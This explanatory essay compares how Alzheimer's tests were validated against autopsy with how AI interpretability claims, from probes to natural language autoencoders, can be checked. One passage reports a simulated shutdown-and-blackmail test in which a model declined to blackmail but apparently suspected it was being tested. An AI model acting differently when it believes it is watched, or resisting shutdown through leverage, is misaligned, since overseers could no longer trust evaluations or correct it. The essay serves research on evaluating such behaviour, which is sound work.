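# Alzheimer's autopsy and AI interpretability: validating a claim when the ground truth comes late or never

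## What does it mean to validate a test, or an interpretability claim?

Validating a test means finding out how often its results are correct. This is fairly simple when someone can check the facts directly. It is harder for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and harder still for interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model.

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, and pathologists recognise it by two kinds of protein deposit in the brain, plaques and tangles. For about a century after Alois Alzheimer described these deposits in 1906, only an autopsy could settle the diagnosis (VandeVrede and Schindler, 2024, *Clinical use of biomarkers in the era of Alzheimer's disease treatments*). A doctor with a living patient had to rely on indirect signs, such as the pattern of memory loss or, much later, the level of a protein in the blood.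 An AI researcher also relies on indirect signs, though for a different reason. The researcher can record every number a model computes, but the numbers are unlabelled, so he or she has to infer whether some of them amount to a plan, a belief or nothing in particular.

In both fields, the *ground truth* is what is actually true, such as whether a patient has the deposits, and the *reference standard* is the best available method for establishing it. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines "reference standard" this way and reserves "gold standard" for a reference that makes no errors. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) notes that researchers have moved towards "reference standard" because of doubts about the validity of many so-called gold standards. If a reference standard is wrong in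 one case out of ten, a flawless test scored against it will appear to be wrong that often too.

A *proxy* is a measurement that stands in for something nobody can observe directly or in time. Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues (2025) used one in *Prevalence of Alzheimer's disease pathology in the community* to estimate how common the disease is among older Norwegians. They measured p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that rises with Alzheimer's pathology, in 11,486 blood samples and counted a high level as a sign of that pathology.

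### How accurate is a test?

Suppose 100 people take a new test, and the reference standard finds the disease in 60 of them. The test is positive in 54 of those 60 and in 4 of the other 40.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Test negative | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the test detects, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 36 out of 40, also 90%. Each is calculated within one column of the table, among people whose condition is already known.

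A patient with a positive result wants to know what share of positive results are true, which is the *positive predictive value*. In the row of positive results, 54 out of 58 are true, or 93%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of negative results that are true, is 36 out of 42, or 86%.

Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. Give the same test to 100 people of whom only 10 have the disease. It detects 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the 90, so only half of the 18 positives are true, although the test itself has not changed. In general:

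positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

VandeVrede and Schindler consider two hypothetical patients who take an Alzheimer's test with this same 90% sensitivity and specificity. One is 75 and has typical Alzheimer's dementia, with an 85% probability of amyloid (the protein in the plaques) before any test. For patients like this, 98% of positive results and 61% of negative results are correct. The other is 60, has noticed some decline that may mean little, and starts from a probability of 20%. For patients like this, 69% of positive results and 97% of negative results are correct. The 90% figures are realistic. *Clinical practice guideline for blood-based biomarkers in the diagnostic workup* (Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues, 2025) sets 90% on both measures as the minimum for a blood test that is to replace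 a brain scan or a spinal-fluid test. The Norwegian data show the effect of prevalence across a whole population. As the pathology became more common with age, the blood test's estimated positive predictive value rose from 59.9% at ages 70 to 74 to 92.6% at 90 or older.

People often mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value. Trevethan attributes this to reversing a conditional, as when someone wrongly concludes that an animal with four legs is likely to be a dog because a dog is likely to have four legs.

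Sensitivity and specificity can also vary with how patients present, which tests they have already had, and how a study defines its reference standard, according to Bossuyt and colleagues. A test that separates obvious cases from healthy volunteers may do much worse among clinic patients with unexplained memory trouble.

A test's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off, since most tests return a number and somebody has to decide where "positive" begins. A lower cut-off catches more cases and flags more healthy people. Aarsland and colleagues used two cut-offs. They ruled the pathology out below 0.40 picograms per millilitre, a level chosen for 95% sensitivity, and counted it as present from 0.63 upwards, a level chosen for 95% specificity. Depending on age, 13.5% to 27.6% of participants had levels between the two and got no clear answer.

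The *AUC*, or area under the curve, summarises a test's performance over all possible cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random true case scores above a random non-case. If three patients score 3, 5 and 8 and two healthy people score 1 and 4, the patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The calculation does not use prevalence, so a high AUC does not show what proportion of a test's positive results will be true in practice.

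### The tools of interpretability

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and converts the result back into text. The numbers computed along the way are its *activations*. Interpretability researchers have built several kinds of tools to read them.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for refusal, a researcher runs the model on many requests, notes which ones it refuses, fits the classifier to the activations at one layer, and then tests it on new requests. The researcher has to pick the property beforehand, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, describes as an inherent limitation.

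A *sparse autoencoder* learns features without anyone choosing a property in advance. It is trained to reconstruct each activation accurately as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary that it learns. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. To find one, they switch a part off, or replace its activations with those from a different prompt (called patching), and see whether the output changes.

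An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained one on about a million examples with known answers (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). A researcher inserts activations from the model under study at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, then types a question after them. In one demonstration, the model under study had learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and the oracle produced the word.

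Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted a method that could do without known answers. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two modules, both language models. The activation verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a short description z. The activation reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training makes the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

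loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry information about the activation, but it may still be false or unreadable, because the loss rewards neither truth nor readability. Training both modules on text summaries first, and penalising drift, kept the output readable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that reconstruction was used because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the accuracy of a description could not be checked directly. The reconstruction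 score is an imperfect proxy for that accuracy. In one case, an NLA described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when the phrase was not there.

### Four kinds of claim

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC also work for these tools if somebody can fill in the columns of the table. This is easy for a refusal probe, since anyone can see whether the model refused, but it is less clear what belongs in the columns for other claims.

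"Ground truth" has two meanings when the thing being tested is an explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes what makes an answer right in the data from what drives the model's output. For example, an image model might recognise boats by the water around them. The boat makes the label correct, but an explanation that points to the water is the accurate one, because it describes the model. Interpretability claims are about this second kind of ground truth. They come in at least four kinds, and each may need a different check.

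The most modest interpretability claim is that some information is **present** in the activations. A refusal probe that does well on fresh requests supports such a claim. The standard in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) would allow the probe's builder to say that refusal is decodable from the layer it reads, but not that the layer computes refusal. Labelled examples are enough to check a claim of presence for a probe. Activation oracles have an additional problem, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone, as anyone with the transcript could.

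A stronger claim is that the model **uses** the information. Networks can encode information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment in which a property that varied randomly and was irrelevant to the model's task could still be decoded well above chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count accurately from certain positions in the final layer, but patching the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching did flip the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Probe accuracy, whether high or low, therefore cannot establish whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing what the model does.

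A third kind of claim is that **this part causes that behaviour**. The standard example is the refusal direction, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in its survey of the field. Researchers take the average activation on requests that the model refuses and subtract the average on matched requests that it grants. Intervening along the resulting direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. That is good evidence of causal influence, but it doesn't explain how refusal works, because the intervention may disturb several features at once or act through a pathway that the model does not normally rely on. Other parts of the network might also produce the same effect, which raises the problem of identifiability, or whether the evidence singles out one explanation. To speak of "the refusal mechanism", a researcher would also need to test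 the alternatives and try requests unlike those in the original experiment.

Published work often conflates these claims. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what the methods behind them could support. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method did. This figure is uncertain because language models did the grading and agreed only moderately, and it drops to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" are treated as mere habits of speech. A mismatch in wording doesn't make the underlying result wrong, but a reader who takes the wording at face value will believe more than the experiments showed.

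Tools that produce plain English make it easier to slide from one claim to another, because one short sentence can imply several. When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was partway through a rhyming couplet, an NLA description indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". This implies that the model has information about rabbits, that it will use that information, and that it intends the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the second claim. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". This at least partly supports the claim that the model uses the information. Whether it also shows intention depends on what counts as an intention in a language model, which the experiment cannot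 settle.

The fourth kind of claim is about what a model **believed or intended**, and these claims are often the ones that matter for safety. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns enough about him to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model did suspect a test, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

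Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they cannot check this against the ground truth, because the model's belief is unobservable, so they tested two predictions. If the descriptions track suspicion, signs of it should appear more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often once a scenario has become more realistic. Both predictions held. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Anthropic reports such signs in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These results support the method, but they don't establish its sensitivity or specificity. Calculating those would require knowing in which transcripts the model did suspect a test.

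## Why was autopsy the standard for Alzheimer's disease, and how good was it?

The first description of Alzheimer's disease linked one patient's symptoms to brain changes that could be seen only under a microscope. The patient was Auguste Deter, a 51-year-old woman whom Alois Alzheimer first examined at the Frankfurt asylum in 1901. According to his report, *Über eine eigenartige Erkrankung der Hirnrinde* (1907), she was intensely jealous of her husband, got lost in her own home, and could name an object correctly and forget it a moment later. After she died in 1906, Alzheimer examined her brain using a silver stain. In a quarter to a third of the nerve cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, he found thick bundles of fibres, now called tangles and known to be made mainly of tau. In places, only the bundle remained where a cell had been. He also found small deposits of an unknown substance,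 now called plaques, throughout the cortex. The larger arteries had hardened, so even this first case had a second possible contributor to the dementia.

One patient could not show that the deposits and the dementia usually occurred together. Better evidence came the same year from Oskar Fischer in Prague, whose work Nitrini (2023) recounts in *The past, present and future of Alzheimer's disease*. Fischer examined the brains of 16 people with senile dementia and found plaques in 12, all of whom had had severe symptoms. He found none in 65 comparison brains, including 45 from people with general paresis, a mental illness caused by syphilis, so plaques were not just a feature of any diseased brain.

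Into the 1970s, most doctors still regarded Alzheimer's disease as a rare dementia of middle age and blamed dementia in old people on hardened arteries. That view gave way partly because Roth, Tomlinson and Blessed had shown in 1966 that dementia tended to be worse in people with more plaques. Once researchers accepted that the dementias of middle age and old age were the same disease, Alzheimer's became very common, and doctors needed rules for diagnosing it.

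### Probable, possible and definite

A working group of American neurologists wrote those rules in *Clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (1984). They are usually called the NINCDS-ADRDA criteria, after the two bodies that convened the group. No laboratory test could settle the diagnosis, so the group graded it by the kind of evidence supporting it. A patient had "probable" Alzheimer's disease if memory and at least one other mental ability had declined progressively, daily life had suffered, and the doctor could find no other cause. "Possible" covered unusual cases, and patients who had a second illness that could have produced dementia but did not seem to be the cause. The disease was "definite" if the patient had met the criteria for probable disease and there was also tissue evidence from a biopsy or, in nearly all cases, an autopsy.

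Knopman, Petersen and Jack (2019), in *A brief history of "Alzheimer disease"*, explain that the group chose "probable" to signal that the stated cause was provisional. Many doctors later dropped the word. Hardly anyone outside the major research centres learned what an autopsy had found, so few of these doctors had a reason to keep it.

### What the pathologist does

Autopsy is slow work, mostly sampling and counting. *Post-mortem histopathology underlying β-amyloid PET imaging following flutemetamol F 18 injection* (Ikonomovic, Buckley and colleagues, 2016) describes the process in a study that compared brain scans with autopsies. The laboratory kept the left half of each brain in formalin for 21 days, cut it into slices a centimetre thick, and took samples from 19 regions. Technicians stained thin sections with silver, which shows plaques and tangles, and with antibodies that attach to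 particular proteins. Two pathologists then graded the plaques in randomly chosen fields of view. A field with no plaques scored 0, one to five plaques scored 1 ("sparse"), six to 19 scored 2 ("moderate"), and 20 or more scored 3 ("frequent"). They recorded 240 scores for each brain.

These counts covered only neuritic plaques, the kind surrounded by swollen and damaged nerve fibres. A full examination also records how far amyloid and tangles have spread. *National Institute on Aging–Alzheimer's Association guidelines for the neuropathologic assessment* (Hyman, Phelps and colleagues, 2012) combined three older scales into one "ABC" score.

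| | What it measures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Thal phase) | How far amyloid has spread | None | Phases 1–2 | Phase 3 | Phases 4–5 |
| B (Braak stage) | How far tangles have spread | None | Stages I–II | Stages III–IV | Stages V–VI |
| C (CERAD score) | How dense neuritic plaques are | None | Sparse | Moderate | Frequent |

Both kinds of spread follow a typical order. Tangles are mostly confined to the entorhinal cortex, a small area near the hippocampus, in Braak stages I and II. They become more abundant in the hippocampus and amygdala in stages III and IV, and are widespread in the cortex by stages V and VI. Pathologists look for amyloid first in the cortex, then in the hippocampus and deeper structures, and finally in the midbrain and cerebellum. They move on to the next group only if the previous one was positive.

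A lookup table converts the three scores into a grade of Alzheimer's neuropathologic change, the term for the plaques and tangles themselves, whatever the person's symptoms were. The grades are "not", "low", "intermediate" and "high". A brain scored A3, B3 and C3 is graded high, but one scored A3, B1 and C3 is graded low because its tangles have barely spread. A brain with tangles but no amyloid is graded "not". If the person had dementia, Hyman and colleagues consider an intermediate or high grade an adequate explanation for it.

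### How often were doctors right?

Beach, Monsell and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease*, compared diagnoses made in life with autopsy findings at the research centres funded by the US National Institute on Aging. Of 1,198 people who had attended a centre and later had an autopsy, they excluded 279 who had not had dementia or whose records were incomplete. The remaining 919 had their last visit, on average, less than a year before death.

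The results depend on how much pathology counts as Alzheimer's disease. The team's slides, *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, give figures for four thresholds. The counts below use the most lenient one, which requires moderate or frequent neuritic plaques and a Braak stage of at least III.

| Diagnosis in life | Autopsy: Alzheimer's | Autopsy: below threshold | Total |
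|---|---|---|---|
| Probable Alzheimer's | 438 | 88 | 526 |
| Possible Alzheimer's | 73 | 49 | 122 |
| Another dementia | 107 | 164 | 271 |
| Total | 618 | 301 | 919 |

If only "probable" counts as a positive diagnosis, sensitivity is 438 out of 618, or 71%, and specificity is 213 out of 301, also 71%. If "possible" counts too, sensitivity rises to 83% and specificity falls to 54%. Across all the combinations, sensitivity ranged from 70.9% to 87.3% and specificity from 44.3% to 70.8%. The doctors were worse at ruling the disease out than at recognising it. Of the patients they diagnosed with some other dementia, 39% had enough plaques and tangles to meet the threshold.

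The doctors in the study were specialists and all the patients had dementia, so the figures do not show how well an ordinary doctor would do or how well anyone could detect early disease. A Brazilian autopsy series, *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* (2017), found a similar sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 47%. Errors on this scale can make a drug look less effective in a trial than it is. In an example from Beach and colleagues, a drug that helps half of people with Alzheimer's will appear to help only 40% of participants if a fifth of them have something else.

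Part of the doctors' error rate came from the choice of threshold for counting a brain as Alzheimer's. Only 427 of the 919 brains met the strictest threshold (frequent plaques and Braak stage V or VI). Switching to it from the lenient threshold lowered the share of "probable" diagnoses that autopsy confirmed from 83% to 62%, although the patients, doctors and slides were the same. Even with the lenient threshold, 88 people seemed to have a false diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's, but the pathologist had still named Alzheimer's as the main disease in 17 of them. Most of the other 71 were clearer mistakes, where the patient had a condition such as frontotemporal degeneration or damage from blocked blood vessels.

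### Would another pathologist have agreed?

All of these figures treat the pathologist as correct. *Multisite assessment of NIA-AA guidelines for the neuropathologic evaluation of Alzheimer's disease* (Montine, Monsell and colleagues, 2016) tested how closely pathologists agree. The researchers sent unstained slides from the same 14 brains to ten centres, where neuropathologists stained and graded them without knowing the earlier grade or each other's results. Agreement on the final grade was high, with an average weighted kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting penalises a two-grade disagreement four times as much as a one-grade disagreement.

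However, all ten sites agreed completely on only 4 of the 14 brains, and between six and nine sites agreed on each of the other ten. Kappa could still be high because most disagreements were small. When the researchers circulated a single set of stained slides, scores varied more for brains with low or intermediate pathology than for severe cases. A study that compares a new test with autopsy therefore has a more reliable standard at the extremes than in the middle, where many patients with early or uncertain disease would fall.

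Agreement fell somewhat when pathologists read shared slides, perhaps because they read their own laboratory's staining best, and it rose when six of them examined slides together. The samples were too small to be sure of either difference. Montine and colleagues had also chosen unusually simple brains, without signs of the other common dementias. Agreement can be much lower for those other dementias. In *Neuropathological consensus criteria for the evaluation of Lewy pathology in post-mortem brains* (2021), raters staged Lewy bodies, the protein clumps found in Parkinson's disease, in 34 brains. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 depending on the staging system.

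High agreement also gives no information about tissue that nobody sampled. Every centre in the Montine study received sections from the same eight regions, so the study measured differences in staining and reading but not in sampling. Hyman and colleagues warn that hippocampal sclerosis, a loss of cells that can itself impair memory, may affect only part of the hippocampus, so a normal-looking section does not exclude it.

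The same slides can give different results depending on how the plaque counts are combined. Under the original CERAD rule, the densest field anywhere in the cortex determines the whole brain's score. Ikonomovic and colleagues also tried averaging 30 measurements in each region and calling the brain abnormal if any regional average exceeded 1.5. A brain with one dense patch of plaques in otherwise clean tissue would be abnormal under the CERAD rule but could be normal under the averaging rule.

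### The criteria kept changing

Beach and colleagues reviewed 25 earlier studies of doctors' accuracy and found sensitivities from 41% to 100% and specificities from 37% to 100%. The rules for diagnosing living patients had not changed since 1984, but the rules for diagnosis at autopsy had changed several times, which may explain some of the spread.

*The neuropathological diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (2019) describes most of the changes to the diagnostic criteria. The 1985 criteria counted plaques of any kind and adjusted the threshold for age. The 1991 CERAD criteria counted only neuritic plaques and took into account whether the person had had dementia. Neither included tangles, although tangles correlate more closely with the severity of dementia than plaques do. The 1997 criteria added tangles, assessed by Braak stage, and the 2012 ABC score added the spread of amyloid. *Data-driven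 thresholds for standardized classification of severe Alzheimer's disease neuropathology* (2026) notes that the 2012 guidelines let laboratories choose between silver and antibody stains for Braak staging, and reports considerable differences between institutions in the stages they assign.

The most important change to the autopsy criteria was dropping the requirement for a history of dementia. Under that requirement, nobody without dementia could be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, however many plaques and tangles a pathologist found. As Knopman and colleagues point out, it made no sense to give the same plaques and tangles different names depending on whether the person had symptoms. They date the change to 1997, but Hyman, who helped write the 1997 criteria, describes them as still requiring a history of dementia and the 2012 guidelines as removing that requirement.

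### Plaques and tangles without dementia

Hyman and colleagues analysed 562 people from the same network of research centres, excluding those whose main disease was a different dementia. Of the 284 with frequent neuritic plaques and tangles at Braak stage V or VI, 91% had moderate or severe dementia. But 95 of the 562 had been cognitively normal at their last assessment, and 21 of those 95 had moderate or frequent plaques together with a Braak stage of III or higher. Under the 2012 table, those 21 had at least an intermediate grade, which would have been an adequate explanation for dementia if they had had it.

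There were exceptions in the other direction too. Ten people had no tangles and few or no plaques, and three of them had dementia.

Some of the 21 may have declined after their last assessment, which was on average 288 days before death for the whole group. Others may have been in an early stage of the disease, since plaques and tangles can appear years before symptoms, or may have been able to tolerate the damage indefinitely. An autopsy cannot distinguish the last two possibilities because it cannot show whether symptoms would have developed later. The 562 were research participants rather than a sample of the population, so 21 in 95 is not an estimate of how common this is among older people.

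### Present, or the cause?

A pathologist who reports plaques and tangles is describing what is on the slide. The slide alone cannot establish that they caused the person's dementia. Similarly, in interpretability, finding that information is present in a model does not establish that the model uses it.

The gap is widest when a brain contains more than one disease, which is common. In the Brazilian series, 132 of the 287 people with dementia had an Alzheimer's diagnosis at autopsy, and 61 of those 132 had at least one other diagnosis, most often vascular disease or Lewy bodies. Suppose a woman with dementia has an intermediate grade of Alzheimer's change, several small strokes and some Lewy bodies. Any of the three might have been enough to cause the dementia, or none might have been enough alone. Hyman and colleagues accept that it is difficult to judge how much each disease contributed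 in a given patient. Their phrase "adequate explanation" is based on how often people with similar brains had dementia, so pathologists who use it are applying a finding about a group to an individual.

Even for patients as a group, the 2012 guidelines by Hyman and colleagues could not rule out that plaques and tangles were by-products of some unknown process. Evidence that amyloid plays a causal part has to come from outside autopsy. Every known genetic cause of Alzheimer's leads to amyloid deposits, and *New landscape of the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (Frisoni, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) reports that two drugs that target amyloid slowed cognitive decline by 27% to 39% in trials. The trials provide evidence from intervention, which autopsy cannot, but they still don't show how much of one patient's dementia was due to amyloid.

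### What made autopsy usable

Autopsy was therefore a good standard for whether plaques and tangles were present, especially when there were many or none, but a much weaker one for why a person had dementia. Knowing whether they were present was often enough to check other tests, since a scan meant to detect amyloid needs to be compared with the amyloid found at autopsy, regardless of how it affected the patient.

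Agreed criteria helped make autopsy a useful standard, even though they were partly a matter of convention and changed over time. In any one study, researchers could choose a threshold before they saw the results, and other laboratories could apply the same threshold to the brains they examined. Beach and colleagues could show how much the choice of threshold mattered only because plaque density and Braak stage had been recorded for every brain.

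**Blinding** kept the scan results from influencing the autopsy grades. In the study by Ikonomovic and colleagues, the pathologists graded the tissue without knowing the patient's history or scan result, and the people who read the scans did not know the pathologists' findings. A pathologist who knows that a scan was positive may look harder for plaques or score a borderline field as moderate instead of sparse, which would make the scan appear more accurate than it is.

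Autopsy also used different evidence from the doctor's diagnosis. The doctor relied on conversation, memory tests and the exclusion of other illnesses, while the pathologist relied on stained tissue. Small strokes could cause symptoms that looked like Alzheimer's and mislead the doctor, but they would not produce plaques in the tissue. If both had relied on the same information, they could have agreed because they made the same mistake. The older criteria that required dementia did allow some overlap, because a doctor who wrongly recorded dementia had already supplied part of the evidence for the diagnosis at autopsy.

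## How were brain scans checked against autopsy?

An amyloid scan is meant to show, in a living person, the amyloid that a pathologist would otherwise find after death. It uses a tracer, a slightly radioactive chemical that sticks to amyloid. Chemists made the first selective tracer, Pittsburgh Compound B, by modifying thioflavin-T, a dye that stains plaques in tissue. Pittsburgh Compound B has a half-life of only 20 minutes, so a hospital needs its own cyclotron to make it. Later tracers use a form of fluorine with a half-life of 110 minutes, which is long enough for a central site to make and deliver them, as Morris, Chalkidou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Diagnostic accuracy of 18F amyloid PET tracers*.

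The scanner uses positron emission tomography, or PET. A technician injects the tracer into a vein, and some of it soon reaches the brain, where it washes out of healthy grey matter fairly quickly but stays bound to amyloid. When one of the tracer's radioactive atoms decays, it emits a positron, which meets a nearby electron and produces two gamma rays travelling in opposite directions. Detectors around the head pick up these pairs, and software works out where they came from.

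The image is too coarse to show individual plaques. White matter, the nerve fibers beneath the cortex, retains some tracer in everyone, so a trained reader looks for signal that has spread into the cortex. Researchers can also divide the signal in the cortex by the signal in the cerebellum, which usually has few plaques, and call the scan positive if the ratio is above a set threshold.

None of this established how often a scan would be right. In October 2008, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that brain tissue examined after death was the most appropriate standard for approving such tracers, according to *Beta-amyloid imaging with florbetaben*. But of the nine accuracy studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, eight used an easier standard, a doctor's diagnosis, and only one used autopsy. Compared with doctors' diagnoses, visual readings had a specificity of 85%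 when the non-cases were healthy volunteers, but 66% in studies that also counted people with mild cognitive impairment (a decline short of dementia) as non-cases. Many of those people may have had plaques, in which case the studies counted correct scans as errors.

### The florbetapir trials

The autopsy study tested florbetapir, one of the fluorine tracers, and the tracer's manufacturer funded it. Clark, Pontecorvo and colleagues (2012) reported the final results in *Cerebral PET with florbetapir compared with neuropathology at autopsy*.

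Waiting for ordinary patients to die could have taken decades, so the team recruited people whom doctors expected to die within six months. The study enrolled 152 people from hospices, nursing homes and clinics in 2009 and early 2010, all of whom agreed to a scan and then an autopsy. Some had advanced dementia, while others had normal cognition and were dying of cancer or heart disease.

Each person was injected with florbetapir, waited 50 minutes and spent ten minutes in the scanner. Three doctors, whose only experience with florbetapir was half a day of training, scored the scans from 0 (no amyloid) to 4 (high levels). They knew nothing about the patients, and the median of their three scores was used as the result. After each death, the laboratory took tissue from six regions of the cortex and from the cerebellum. Software measured the percentage of grey matter coloured by an antibody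 stain, and raters who did not know the scan results graded the plaques on silver-stained slides.

The first analysis used 35 autopsies, six to settle the procedure and 29 for the test. Those 29 people died an average of 99 days after their scans. Fifteen met the criteria for Alzheimer's disease at autopsy, and 14 of the 15 had positive scans, a sensitivity of 93%. The 14 people who did not meet the criteria all had negative scans. For three participants, the scan matched the autopsy but the doctor's diagnosis had been wrong.

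The one missed case was an 88-year-old whose scan got a middle score of 1, when a positive result required 2. The tissue contained plenty of amyloid, and the scan had probably picked it up, since the ratio of signal in the cortex to signal in the cerebellum was 1.23. Across all 35 brains, everyone with Alzheimer's pathology had a ratio of at least 1.17, and everyone without it had a ratio of 1.09 or lower. A cut-off between those values would have sorted every case correctly, but a perfect cut-off is much easier to find once the answers are known.

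Fourteen brains are too few to establish that false positives are rare. Even with no errors among them, the 95% confidence interval for specificity had a lower bound of 77%. The team therefore also scanned 74 healthy people aged 18 to 50 and mixed their images with 40 from the older group, so that readers could not guess which were which. The readers called all 74 negative. Nobody examined these people's brain tissue, so the result assumes they had no plaques. That is a safe assumption at their age, but scans of young, healthy people are weak evidence about false positives in 80-year-olds.

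Clark and colleagues then extended the study to 59 autopsies. This time five doctors rated each scan as positive or negative, and the majority decided the result. A brain counted as positive if it had moderate or frequent plaques.

| Time from scan to autopsy | Plaque-positive brains with a positive scan | Plaque-negative brains with a negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 27 of 28 (96%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
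| 1 to 2 years | 9 of 11 (82%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| All | 36 of 39 (92%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

### Which brains count as positive?

Sensitivity and specificity also depended on how pathologists summarised the plaques. Ikonomovic and colleagues studied 106 brains from trials of flutemetamol, a close chemical relative of Pittsburgh Compound B. They compared the same scans and readers' verdicts with both the usual CERAD score, set by the densest field, and their own fuller score, based on regional averages. In 15 cases, all close to the threshold, one score classed the brain as normal and the other as abnormal.

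| Standard | Abnormal brains with a positive scan | Normal brains with a negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller score | 69 of 76 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Single CERAD score | 63 of 69 (91%) | 28 of 37 (76%) |

The fuller score is a fairer comparison because it averages over the region, and a scanner with a resolution of about 6 millimetres cannot resolve one dense microscope field. The team had also chosen this score as its standard in advance. Choosing it afterwards because the scan did better against it would have biased the test in the scan's favour. Different pathologists recorded the two scores, which may account for some of the disagreements.

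Even the fuller score did not measure exactly what the tracer detects. Regulators had asked for a count of neuritic plaques, which are defined by their damaged nerve fibres, but the tracer binds to the amyloid in the plaques, not to the fibres. One of the three scans still counted as false positives under the trial's definition was arguably right about the amyloid. That brain had hardly any neuritic plaques, but more diffuse amyloid covered 9.4% of the grey matter sampled. Under the 2012 criteria, it would have had an intermediate grade of Alzheimer's change.

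Some of the seven missed brains were near the threshold, but four were severely shrunken, which makes it difficult to tell grey matter from white. Readers were less likely to call such scans positive but no less confident in their answers, so a doctor could not have spotted this kind of error from their confidence.

The Centiloid scale replaces the yes-or-no reading with a number that is comparable between tracers and scanners. Zero is the average for healthy young adults, and 100 is the average for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. If R is the ratio of cortex to cerebellum, then for a given tracer and method:

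Centiloids = 100 × (R − average R in young adults) ÷ (average R in Alzheimer's dementia − average R in young adults)

If the two averages were 1.0 and 2.0, a patient with a ratio of 1.3 would score 30. *Comparison of amyloid PET measured in Centiloid units with neuropathological findings* (Amadoru, Doré and colleagues, 2020) compared scores from old scans with autopsy records for 49 people. The best cut-off was 9.5 for detecting any neuritic plaques, 20.1 for moderate or frequent plaques, and 46.9 for an intermediate or high grade of Alzheimer's neuropathologic change, which also takes tangles into account. A patient who scored 30 would therefore count as positive for moderate or frequent plaques, but probably not for an intermediate or high grade of the disease.

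These cut-offs are less precise than they look. Only two of the 49 people scored between 15 and 35, and one of them scored 20.1, which is the cut-off itself. Three other autopsy studies that Amadoru and colleagues cite put the same boundary at 12.2, 19 and 24.1.

### Scanning for tangles

Plaques are only part of the diagnosis, so researchers also wanted a scan for tangles. The tracer flortaucipir binds to tangles, and Fleisher, Pontecorvo and colleagues (2020), in *Positron Emission Tomography Imaging with [18F]flortaucipir and Postmortem Assessment of Alzheimer Disease*, tested it with much the same design. Of 156 terminally ill people who had a scan, 73 died during the study, and 67 of them had a valid autopsy. Three of the 67 served as test cases, which left 64.

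Five readers examined the same images for advanced tangle pathology, Braak stage V or VI. Their sensitivities ranged from 92% to 100%, but their specificities ranged from 52% to 92%. Fleisher told Alzforum, in *Flortaucipir Autopsy Study Published*, that small, separate bright spots had probably caused the false positives and that training could reduce them. *A review of the flortaucipir literature for positron emission tomography imaging* reports that the majority verdict had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 80.0%, but a patient whose scan is read by one doctor does not get the benefit of a majority.

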